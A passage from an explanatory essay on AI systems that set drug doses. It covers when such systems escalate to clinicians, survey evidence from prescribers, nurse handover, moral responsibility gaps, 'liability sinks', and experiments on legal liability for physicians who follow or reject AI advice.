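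*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) separated these two kinds of uncertainty in a model related to the AI Clinician. The method in effect compares many plausible versions of the same model. If their predictions differ, the model has too little data. If they all predict that the patient could do very well or very badly, the outcome itself is hard to predict. The uncertainty from lack of data was highest for patient states that rarely appeared in the records, as it should be. This was a proof of concept in a simplified model of sepsis, and it doesn't show that the signal would be reliable at the bedside.

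Another approach is to train a program on past cases to learn when to defer to a clinician. Such a program may not defer when it should for kinds of patients missing from its training data. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared learned deferral with uncertainty estimates on a large set of eye data, including cases unlike the training data, and found the estimates promising as a signal for deferral.

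The two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Doctors may disagree only because nobody has run the right trial, in which case better evidence would help. A patient can also present both problems at once.

Still, the distinction affects when the rule has the AI call. When a case is unfamiliar to the software, a clinician can examine the patient, ask questions or phone a specialist, so *q* may be well below *p*. When medical opinion is divided, the clinician may be no better than the AI at avoiding harm. If *p* and *q* are both 10%, the rule gives zero, and the AI never calls. But the patient's wishes should count most when the choice is between two defensible doses, as they did for Daniel's chemotherapy. Unless *H* includes the harm of giving a treatment the patient would have refused, the rule will leave these decisions to the software.

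### What 136 prescribers said

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American prescribers about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. Three quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were nurse practitioners. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it if the patient's condition was not complex, and 14% if it was. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, 5% or fewer supported it.

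The survey described an escalation mechanism that halts the AI and sends the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this mechanism, though they would not necessarily permit it with one.

Respondents also compared the safety of two AIs with that of an AI that never escalates, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". An AI with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71, while one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, meaning respondents rated it less safe than an AI that never escalates. That view is reasonable if staff would become less vigilant because they trusted the AI to escalate. But the survey explained escalation and said little about calibration, so some respondents may have just preferred the option that sounded better.

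No single option for who should set the threshold won a majority. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that include patients together got 59.5%, while AI companies got 5.3%. Respondents seem to have seen the threshold as more than a technical setting, which fits the ethical choices implicit in *H* and *C*.

LaRocco and colleagues then described two cases that an AI had escalated, without using the technical names for the uncertainty. About 60% of respondents thought the cases called for fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would have approached both in the same way. Their preferred displays differed too:

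| Why the AI is unsure | Show competing drugs with the AI's confidence in each | Show only the patient's data |
|---|---|---|
| Several drugs are defensible | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| Its training data contain few such patients | 36.9% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues argue that the AI should show no recommendation for an unfamiliar patient, because it has no sound basis for one and the clinician might follow it anyway. Under half of the respondents agreed. The argument is still good, because an AI's confidence in each option is least trustworthy when it has data on few similar patients.

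### Whom the prescribers blamed

The survey also described four versions of a case in which an AI issues a new prescription and the patient then has a serious reaction. In two versions, the AI didn't report its confidence or call anyone. In the other two, it reported its confidence and escalated to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Within each pair, the AI had low confidence in one version and high confidence in the other. Respondents scored the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient, each from 0 to 5.

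On average, respondents gave organisations more responsibility than individuals in all four versions. The gap was least clear when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. When the AI did not call a clinician, respondents blamed the organisations behind it more if it had reported high confidence (by 0.29 points). When it did call, they blamed the clinician slightly less if it had reported high confidence (by 0.16 points). Patients got the lowest scores throughout, although they had consented to the use of AI.

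The average for individuals can be low even if respondents blamed the clinician heavily, because it combines the clinician with the patient, whom hardly anyone blamed. LaRocco and colleagues note an exception to the pattern in the versions where the AI escalated, and conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI is open about its uncertainty. But in those versions the clinician had also reviewed and approved the prescription, which could by itself explain the extra blame. The survey also didn't vary the kind of uncertainty, so it can't support their separate suggestion that developers should answer for harm in unfamiliar cases and clinicians for harm in ambiguous ones.

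Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. LaRocco and colleagues think this probably made the results more negative. The questions were about prescribing in general, so the answers are weak evidence about an insulin pump that many patients already trust. Survey answers also don't show what a clinician would do when many patients are waiting.

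### How much autonomy is left?

LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI that meets their conditions would have little real autonomy. It would have to call a clinician when unsure, report which kind of uncertainty it has, and record its reasoning for each decision. They think such a system would look more like closely supervised decision support than an independent agent.

Whether LaRocco and colleagues are right depends largely on how many cases the AI escalates. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads clinic notes about Ugandan children with epilepsy and predicts which drugs the doctor prescribed. Its first choice matched the doctor's in 70% of visits in one group of patients and 75% in another. It matched in 95% of the half of cases where it was most confident, and in 99% of the most confident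 quarter. If the AI handled only those cases, a specialist would still see between half and three quarters of the total. This supports LaRocco and colleagues up to a point, but halving specialists' caseload would be a large change in a country with very few of them.

The study measured agreement about drugs, not doses, and a doctor's choice isn't always right. Some disagreements would also be harmless, so a 95% match doesn't mean that *p* is 5%.

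By contrast, the insulin app that Kobayati and colleagues tested sent only large dose changes to clinicians, about a tenth of its recommendations. The app escalated based on the size of the change rather than low confidence, but the example shows that a system can have a firm rule for escalation and still make most dose changes without a clinician.

The other two conditions limit the AI's autonomy less. A record of the AI's reasoning lets an auditor examine a dose afterwards without delaying it, and the kind of uncertainty matters to the clinician only once the AI has called. So the conditions rule out level 4 but not level 3, which includes escalation by definition. The AI is as autonomous as before for the doses it doesn't escalate.

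LaRocco and colleagues consider the objection that tight limits on what the AI may do could replace calibrated confidence. They reply that an AI with authority to prescribe needs some signal of uncertainty for each decision. That seems right for a preventive drug like ruxolitinib, where nothing measurable warns of a wrong dose. It is less convincing for a closed-loop noradrenaline pump, which can compare its predicted blood pressure with the monitor's reading and call a clinician when they differ. A limit on the infusion rate would catch many of the remaining errors.

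### Handing over to a nurse

A well-timed call helps only if someone can act on it. In the SAM project's interviews about an AI-controlled insulin pump, a hospital educator described a patient whose glucose stays at about two and a half times the usual upper limit even though the pump is already at the highest rate in its regimen. The educator asked whether the pump should keep raising the rate, and "At what point does it say, there's something really not happening right here?" The tube might have come loose. If so, more insulin would do nothing until somebody reconnected it, at which point the patient would get too much.

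The pump has to call early enough for a nurse to respond. If a nurse usually takes five minutes to reach the bed and understand the problem, the pump should call when the patient may no longer be safe in five minutes, even if the next dose is acceptable.

An AI that calls earlier also calls more often. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one professional in intensive care can face over 1,000 alarms in a shift. The escalation rule could make this worse even when it works perfectly. At the 2% threshold, 49 of every 50 calls would concern a dose that would have done no harm. A nurse who learns this will probably review the next call less carefully, which raises *q*. If *q* rises from 1% to 4%, the right threshold becomes 5%, and a pump that still calls at 3% passes the decision to someone more likely to get it wrong.

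The nurse also needs to know what has been happening. One nurse in the interviews said that adjusting pumps is part of looking over the patient, so a nurse who no longer does it may arrive with a weaker grasp of the case. Staff wanted to see what the AI was doing and to know that it was checking the same things they would. For the insulin patient, a useful screen would show the recent doses, the predicted and measured glucose, and whether the problem is an unfamiliar patient or an unexplained response. If the regimen needs changing, the AI should also call a doctor, because a nurse may not have the authority to change it.

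Staff also wanted to be able to override the pump. This matters for safety because a pump can't call a clinician about something it doesn't measure. The same nurse said you can sometimes tell just by looking at a patient that things are about to go badly. The autonomous pump in the interviews was hypothetical, so the interviews are more useful for identifying problems than for showing which handover works.

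Somebody must also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. The safest fallback varies by drug, as these rough examples show:

| Treatment | If the AI stops it | If the AI continues the last dose |
|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline infusion | Blood pressure may collapse within minutes | Pressure may drift too high or too low |
| Insulin infusion | Glucose rises, usually over hours | Glucose may fall dangerously if feeding has stopped |
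| Renewal of an epilepsy drug | The patient may run out and have a seizure | A few more days at the old dose are usually safe |

A pump could also keep adjusting within narrower limits and call a second person after a minute or two. But until someone arrives, it has no human backup, so it is running at level 4.

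## Who is morally responsible when an AI-set dose harms a patient?

If a pump sounds an alarm and nobody responds in time, or it gives a harmful dose without sounding one, several people and organisations usually share the responsibility. As autonomy rises, less of the blame can fairly fall on the clinician at the bedside, and more belongs to the company that built the system and the hospital that chose to use it. The AI itself can't bear any of the blame. Sometimes nobody will be to blame, but somebody still owes the patient an explanation.

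### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers think a person is to blame for a harm only if they had control over the decision or action (the control condition) and understood enough about the action and its likely consequences (the epistemic condition). *Artificial intelligence in health care*, by Habli, Lawton and Porter, applies these conditions to AI dosing in sepsis. Failing either condition is an excuse, unless the person lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence. A nurse who never looked at the monitor, for example, isn't excused by not knowing the patient's blood pressure.

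An invented accident shows how the two conditions weaken. A patient in septic shock has a blood pressure sensor fixed to a pole, level with the heart. Somebody lowers the bed by 30 centimetres and forgets to lower the sensor. The sensor is now too high, so the monitor reads about 22 millimetres of mercury too low. The noradrenaline dose rises until the monitor shows 65 again, when the true pressure is about 87. After hours of excess noradrenaline, the patient loses two fingers to poor blood supply.

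At level 0, the nurse raises the rate herself, so she controls the dose. She could have found the error by checking the sensor's height. If she skipped that check, it is fair to blame her.

At level 1, a screen suggests the higher rate and the nurse accepts it. She still makes the final decision and can check the sensor. But Habli and colleagues point out that a clinician who makes the final decision can't change how the software reaches its recommendation, or be sure that it reflects what they are trying to achieve. For example, electronic records omit the fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath, so a program might recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. Other errors leave no visible sign for the clinician to catch.

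At level 2, the pump raises the rate, and the clinician controls it only while paying attention. The monitor shows a reassuring 65, so the rising dose may be the only sign of a problem.

At level 3, the doctor is with other patients. If the software treats the sudden drop in pressure as worsening shock, nothing triggers an alarm, because the reading then responds to the drug as predicted. The doctor doesn't know about these doses, and she had control only earlier, when she chose the target and the maximum rate. At level 4 there is no human backup, and the only people who had any control are those who built, chose or started the pump.

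The developers don't fully meet the traditional conditions for responsibility either. Habli and colleagues argue that nobody can completely specify good sepsis care in advance, because doctors treat sepsis in different ways and best practice changes. Even the designers may be unable to explain many of a system's decisions. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody robustly meets the conditions.

### The responsibility gap

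Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that somebody should seemingly answer for, although nobody had enough control or knowledge to be blamed fairly. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 paper, which Giubilini (2025) quotes in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine fixes its rules, so a failure can be traced back to them, but a learning machine can change its rules during use. Matthias concluded that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

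One of his examples was a program for detecting lung cancer that misses few cancers but raises more false alarms. A healthy person might go through unnecessary treatment, and nobody seems to be responsible. The example is odd because the program's designers chose that trade-off.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) explains that Matthias thought society must either use learning machines and accept harms for which nobody is responsible, or give up the machines and their benefits. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued for giving up autonomous weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for what the weapons do.

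Sparrow's conclusion doesn't transfer easily to medicine, because people already accept that some medical harms are nobody's fault. A patient may die from an allergic reaction that no test could have predicted, and few people would conclude that doctors should never have used the drug. An AI-set dose seems different because somebody decided to let a machine set it, and the patient can reasonably ask why.

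Matthias's argument also covers fewer dosing systems than one might expect. d-Nav and several of the noradrenaline loops follow rules that people chose in advance. Even the AI Clinician amounts to a list of one recommended treatment for each patient state, and its developers could read the whole list before anybody used it.

They couldn't tell from the list whether the doses are good for patients. But this is ignorance about the effects of treatment, which trials can reduce. A company that sold such a program without adequate trials couldn't use its ignorance as an excuse, because it would be negligent. A responsibility gap is most plausible when a system has done well in good trials and then causes harm in a way nobody could have anticipated.

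### Can an AI answer for a harm?

Festor's scale places the burden of responsibility on the AI from level 3 upward. This can be literally true only if an AI is capable of being responsible. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) says that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and that AI does none of these. Giubilini adds that a tool can't feel ashamed or suffer punishment.

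Danaher describes a proposal by Christian List to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and to give them a certain kind of moral and legal responsibility. The comparison doesn't work well for a pump. A company can pay compensation, change its procedures and send somebody to meet the patient, but a pump can do these things only through the people who own or make it. Holding the pump responsible would in practice mean holding those people responsible.

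Blaming the AI could also leave the patient worse off. The patient who lost two fingers may want to know what happened, why nobody noticed, and whether it could happen to somebody else. The pump's log can help with the first question, but only people can explain why the hospital let the pump run unwatched. If the official answer is that the AI was responsible, nobody has to explain that decision. A language model could write a fluent apology, but this would give the patient no reason to think anybody regretted what happened.

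People can owe an explanation without being at fault. Giubilini discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver should still apologise to the family and explain what happened. According to the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people. But on Kiener's view, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase they couldn't have known was behind it owes no apology, because nobody has an obligation to guard against hidden vases.

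A doctor who starts a level 3 pump meets both of Kiener's conditions. She helped cause the injury by starting the pump, and doctors have a professional obligation to prevent harm to their patients. She therefore owes the patient an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, and so does the hospital. The entry "AI" on Festor's scale is reasonable as a claim that no clinician is to blame for each separate dose, but not as an account of who must answer to the patient.

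### Does choosing the tool make the clinician responsible?

The simplest alternative is to hold the clinician responsible. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, "the buck generally stops with the treating clinician", unless the technology had a fault that the clinician could not have foreseen or discovered. Doctors are already expected to judge when to use drugs and devices made by others. Danaher reports Di Nucci's stricter view that people who delegate a decision to a machine keep all their responsibility for the outcome. On this view, hospital managers who let a program divide up their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves.

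Smith, Birchley and Ives (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, object that holding clinicians responsible puts them in an impossible position. A doctor can ask a colleague to explain their reasoning but can't question an opaque program that way, and the hospital uses the program because it is supposed to detect things that doctors miss. The doctor is then at fault for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Habli and colleagues describe a related dilemma: if clinicians work out every dose themselves, the AI adds little, but if they accept its advice blindly, they give up much of their control and knowledge.

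Smith and colleagues also doubt that clinicians freely choose these tools. In their example, NICE has advised that doctors may use a system, the hospital has paid for it, the clinician's insurer expects its use, and the patient has asked for it. The clinician could refuse, but would be under a lot of pressure not to. A nurse who starts a night shift with six AI-controlled pumps already running has even less choice.

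The objection is less convincing when a dose is obviously wrong. Doctors can't always check a program's reasoning, but they can often recognise a dangerous dose, as they usually did in the simulation at Imperial College. It is fair to blame a clinician who had time to look and still accepted a tenfold overdose. Smith and colleagues agree that clinicians are responsible for following glaringly dangerous advice. It would be much less fair to blame one for accepting a dose 40% too high if the system had a good record and nothing about the patient suggested an error.

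### Sharing responsibility with developers and hospitals

Smith and colleagues think that clinicians and software companies should share responsibility. On the account they use, someone is responsible for the consequences of an action if they acted freely and the consequences were reasonably foreseeable. The company was free not to sell its system, and it can foresee that the system will sometimes give harmful advice and that clinicians will sometimes follow it. It doesn't have to foresee the exact error to be responsible. Smith and colleagues call the outputs of a learning system "foreseeably unforeseeable". They also think a warning to double-check everything removes only some of the company's responsibility, because the company knows that clinicians won't catch every error.

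Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma so intensively that few of them died. No hospital used the model, but a busy one relying on it might have sent home patients who needed intensive care. Smith and colleagues think the clinician and the company could share responsibility in such a case. A clinician should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a developer should ask why the data suggest the opposite. Dosing programs learn from records with the same weakness, so their developers can foresee this kind of mistake.

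The makers of the noradrenaline pump could also have foreseen the accident with the bed. Any intensive care nurse could have told them that beds move and that staff sometimes forget the sensor. If they never tested for this, they share the blame with the person who lowered the bed.

The main difficulty is that sharing responsibility can dilute it. Smith and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on criteria before using a system and then examine each incident, but they don't say how to calculate each party's share. They also accept that it may be nearly impossible to trace a harmful recommendation to one engineer's work, so the company would have to answer as a group. LaRocco and colleagues warn that when many parties are involved, clinicians may end up answering for AI actions they can't verify. Kiener (2025) thinks the usual diagnosis is backwards and that there is an abundance of responsibility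 for harm from AI, because many agents are responsible for it. If he is right, the practical problem is deciding what each of them must do.

Hospitals often deserve a large share of the responsibility because they choose the level of autonomy, decide how many pumps each nurse covers, and arrange who answers the alarms. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (2026) says that responsibility for patient care stays with professionals and with the institutions that use the AI. Institutions seem to get less attention than they should. Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, reviewed 187 studies and reported significant gaps in the research on organisational responsibility. But their search favoured biomedical and technical journals, so it may have missed relevant work by philosophers and lawyers.

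A hospital can test a supplier's software on its own patients' records or refuse to buy it, which a nurse can't. This is a reason to hold the hospital responsible even though it may understand the software no better than its staff do. A more serious worry is that blaming the hospital as a whole could shield the manager who cut the night staff. To prevent this, the hospital could put a named manager in charge of the system, with the authority to stop its use. Holding hospitals responsible also works less well for insulin at home, where no hospital supervises the doses. The main organisations that could be held responsible there are the manufacturer and the clinic that prescribed the app.

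### Is there really a gap?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if people can trace responsibility for the harm to a human, there is no gap, and if they can't, there is no suitable target for blame, so the demand to blame somebody is a mistake and there is still no gap.

Giubilini describes another of Tigard's arguments, that human decisions are opaque too. Doctors may have biases they don't know about, yet people still expect them to answer for their decisions. A doctor whose dosing system harms a patient can likewise answer for using it. If the system was better at dosing than she was, she can say that she used it in the patient's best interest, and this may be a perfectly good answer.

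Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reply that arguments of this kind take for granted that the present standard of care is good enough and that the opacity of doctors' own judgement is acceptable. Lang and colleagues add that causing a harm isn't enough to make someone morally responsible for it, especially when many people contributed. They want those involved to take on the responsibility jointly. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer could agree, before the first patient uses a pump, who will meet and answer to anyone it harms.

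The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by responsibility. Giubilini argues that denying the gap makes sense if responsibility means owing an explanation, since a doctor can owe one without being to blame. There may still be a gap if responsibility means blame. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) also connects the debate to much older disputes about responsibility.

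Tigard's view is therefore persuasive about explanations, provided the person who owes one can give it. A doctor can't explain much if she can't see the pump's log or find out how the manufacturer tested the pump, though she can still apologise.

### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and argues that some of them are good. His argument concerns tragic choices, where obligations or values conflict and whatever a person does leaves something important undone. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may feel guilty whichever she chooses. People sometimes cope by denying the conflict, delegating the choice, or making it and living with the regret. Delegating to another person moves the burden to them. A machine wouldn't suffer, so delegating to it could spare everybody, but only if nobody then insists on blaming a human for the result.

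A similar problem would arise in dosing if two patients needed noradrenaline and the hospital had enough for only one. A program could choose between them and spare the doctor years of regret. Danaher would allow this only if people were confident that the program was reliable and took the conflicting values into account. He also suggests insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

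One danger is agency laundering, in which an organisation hides its own responsibility behind a machine. Danaher proposes that people discuss openly, in advance, whether a choice really is tragic. That would help, but it wouldn't fully settle the noradrenaline case. If bad planning caused the shortage, the choice between the two patients may still be tragic, but the managers would be responsible for the shortage.

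Most harmful doses don't involve a tragic choice. Leaving a sensor at the wrong height, for example, is an ordinary mistake. Daniel's choice between longer survival and fewer side effects is closer to a tragic one, but it is his choice, and a machine shouldn't make it just to spare his oncologist. Danaher also suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable *because* it hides how it balances competing values, which is hard to reconcile with the patient's claim to an explanation. His argument may justify a few responsibility gaps in dosing, mostly where drugs are scarce.

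### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Hospitals often try to prevent a gap in responsibility by naming a human who makes the final decision. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that this can make responsibility less fair. A clinician can become a "liability sink", absorbing the consequences of an AI's error without real control over it, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. In one of their examples, an AI recommends insulin, and the clinician may not know that the AI is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

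Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same position. A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside, and a clinician can protect the company by taking the blame. Lawton and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but unable to do anything. A level 3 pump could similarly sound its alarm when the patient's blood pressure was already collapsing. The nurse who reached the bed a minute later would be the easiest person to blame because they were the last one in charge.

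The problem can be just as bad at level 2. Suppose a nurse officially supervises eight pumps, and each changes its dose once a minute. She would have to check 480 changes an hour, or one every 7.5 seconds, without doing anything else. If one of those changes harms a patient, investigators can hold her responsible and look no further. Her official role makes it less obvious that the hospital gave nobody a realistic chance to catch the error. Blaming her would also give the company less reason to improve the pump, and the patient would have to rely on her for an explanation she can't give.

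The nurse may suffer as well. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in safety incidents often feel responsible even when the fault lies with the organisation, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress, or die by suicide. Learning from the incident can help them cope, but it is hard to learn from an error that nobody can explain. Clinicians who fear being put in this position may turn the AI off, and patients would lose any benefit it offered.

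It can be fair to hold a human responsible for a dose set by AI. A physician who reviews one insulin plan per patient each morning may have enough time, information and authority to be a real check on the system. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) examines Dora, an AI that phones patients in the British health service for routine consultations, such as follow-ups after cataract surgery. It considers using a system acceptable only if nobody affected, including clinicians, could reasonably object to how it distributes benefits, risks and limits on people's freedom. By that test, the nurse with eight pumps could reasonably object to her position, but the physician reviewing insulin plans probably couldn't.

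### Duties before the harm and blame after it

Smith and colleagues distinguish forward-looking responsibility, a duty to prevent harm, from backward-looking responsibility for harm that has happened. A company has a forward-looking duty to consider how its system could hurt patients and to reduce those risks, or explain why a risk is too small to need action. Testing before release isn't enough because, as Habli and colleagues point out, an AI can change how clinicians work, which may undermine the assumptions behind those tests. Developers and hospitals therefore have to keep monitoring the system, including how much staff rely on it, and report any harm they find.

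Clear duties also make it easier to blame people fairly. If the manufacturer has a duty to test what happens when a sensor is at the wrong height, it can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know. Its ignorance was negligent, so the harm no longer falls into a responsibility gap. If everybody did what they should have and the patient still lost two fingers, nobody is to blame, but the hospital still owes the patient an explanation.

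The table shows a suggested division of duties and blame for an AI that doses noradrenaline. In each case, blame is fair only if the person or organisation could reasonably have acted differently.

| Level | | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duties before | Check the suggested dose against the patient's condition | Allow time for checking and protect staff who disagree with the AI | Validate the doses and disclose the system's goal and known weaknesses |
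| 1 | Blame after | Accepting a plainly wrong dose | Pressing staff to accept advice | Foreseeable errors that users could not detect |
| 2 | Duties before | Watch both the blood pressure and the dose | Limit the number of pumps each person watches | Make unusual changes in dose easy to notice |
| 2 | Blame after | Ignoring a visible problem | Giving one person too many pumps | A display that hid the problem |
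| 3 | Duties before | Choose a suitable patient, target and maximum rate, and answer alarms | Ensure that somebody can respond in time, and audit doses that nobody reviewed | Test whether the system calls when it should, and monitor it after release |
| 3 | Blame after | A careless choice at the start, or an ignored alarm | Too few staff to answer alarms | Missed calls that proper testing would have revealed |
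| 4 | Duties before | Choose a suitable patient, if a clinician is involved at all | Justify running without human backup, and report harm | Show that the system can handle every situation within its scope |
| 4 | Blame after | Starting it for an unsuitable patient | Using it outside its scope or without good evidence | Failures within its scope that proper testing would have revealed |

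## Who is legally liable for that harm?

At present, the clinician or the hospital would usually have to compensate the patient who lost two fingers, even if software suggested the dose. The manufacturer becomes more likely to be sued as the clinician's role in the decision shrinks. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from general rules.

### Careless people and defective products

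To win a negligence claim, a patient has to show that the defendant owed them a duty, fell short of it and injured them as a result. A doctor's duty is to meet the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. A patient harmed by a competent decision therefore can't win damages for negligence.

A product liability claim is based on a defect in a product. Liability is usually strict, meaning that the manufacturer has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. American courts recognise defects in how a company made a particular item, defects in the design, and inadequate warnings. In the accident with the lowered bed, the pump's failure to detect a misplaced sensor might be a design defect. The warnings might be inadequate if the manual never mentioned the sensor's height.

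American courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to healthcare software, reasoning that it only advises a doctor, who then decides. That reasoning fits level 1 but not level 3.

### Eight outcomes of one cancer dose

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these rules to a cancer drug. In its scenario, an AI recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI can be right or wrong, and the physician can follow or reject its advice. In a later experiment based on this scenario, the standard dose was 900 milligrams every three weeks and the unusual one was 4,500.

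| AI recommends | AI is | Physician | Dose given | Result | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Standard | Good | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Unusual | Injury | Probably |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Standard | Injury | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unusual | Good | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows | Unusual | Good | No |
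| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Standard | Injury | No |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Unusual | Injury | Probably |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Standard | Good | No |

The physician is probably liable only when an unusual dose injures the patient, whatever the AI recommended. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the "safest" legal use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool".

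This rule can reward worse care. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients do badly on the standard dose, but only 20 do badly on an AI's unusual doses. A physician who ignores the AI has twice as many injured patients, but because she kept to the standard, none has a good claim. If she follows the AI, she could face 20 claims. The rule sensibly protects patients from doctors who experiment on them. In 2019 a court would have had little reason to see an AI's fivefold dose as anything but an experiment.

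The standard of care can change, because it depends on what competent doctors do. American courts often protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. If enough oncologists relied on an AI, following its unusual dose would become defensible. Rejecting that dose would probably remain defensible for some time, because the same rule protects doctors who follow the older practice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that physicians could eventually be negligent for not using an AI that would have prevented an error.

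### How lay people judge the physician

In the United States, lay jurors often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might judge the cancer scenario. They recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses, excluding the rest mainly because of failed comprehension checks. Each person read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended the standard or the unusual dose and the physician accepted or rejected it. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

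In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. Participants gave higher ratings to decisions they thought more reasonable.

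| Recommended dose and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper gives one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

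Tobia and colleagues conclude that lay people give a physician credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI. A physician who rejects an unusual recommendation and gives the standard dose therefore gains no clear protection. In the analysis by Price and colleagues, by contrast, the standard dose protects her completely. Jurors may be more willing than the legal rules suggest to excuse a physician who trusted the software.

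The advantage of following the AI seems to have shrunk. In 2020, Americans rated accepting a standard recommendation 1.9 points above rejecting it, but in 2023 the gap was 0.7. For the unusual dose, the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI use became more common. The comparison is rough because the second study worded the question differently and recruited people through another company.

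Tacconelli and colleagues think the German physicians also considered both factors. The evidence for this is weak, because the physicians' ratings of accepting or rejecting the AI's dose did not differ significantly between standard and nonstandard doses. The ratings could equally mean that they simply preferred physicians who followed the AI.

Daniel's oncologist would be in an awkward position if the full dose were standard and the AI recommended it. Giving him less would put her in the bottom row of the table, which had the lowest average in every group. Her best defence would be a record of what Daniel wanted. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) advises clinicians to write down their reasons whenever they accept or reject a program's suggestion.

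These experiments leave out much of a trial. A lay person may not realise how alarming a fivefold dose is until an expert witness explains it. Most malpractice cases also settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

Newer experiments with mock jurors have mostly been about X-rays and scans, but they show a similar penalty for disagreement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. According to Penn State's *how ai integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, telling mock jurors the AI's error rate made them less inclined to hold the radiologist liable. That seems fair, since a radiologist has good reason to overrule a program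 that often raises false alarms. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that in a 2026 study, the share of mock jurors who blamed the radiologist fell to 53% if the radiologist had read the scan twice.

Dosing software could create the same evidence against a clinician, because it can record every override. Doctors in the simulation at Imperial College rejected many safe doses. If a real patient were harmed after such a rejection, a lawyer could show the jury the dose the doctor had refused. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the 2026 study, told Radiology Business that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

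### How the target moves with autonomy

At level 1, the patient's main claim is against the clinician who accepted the dose. If the hospital employs her, it is usually liable for her negligence too. In the United States, the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for drugs, may give the software company some protection. Etkin and Joralemon explain that under this doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the prescriber doesn't have to warn the patient, because the prescriber knows the patient and can pass the warning on. The doctrine covers only failures to warn, and some scholars doubt that a doctor can act as the intermediary when she can't see how the software reached its recommendation.

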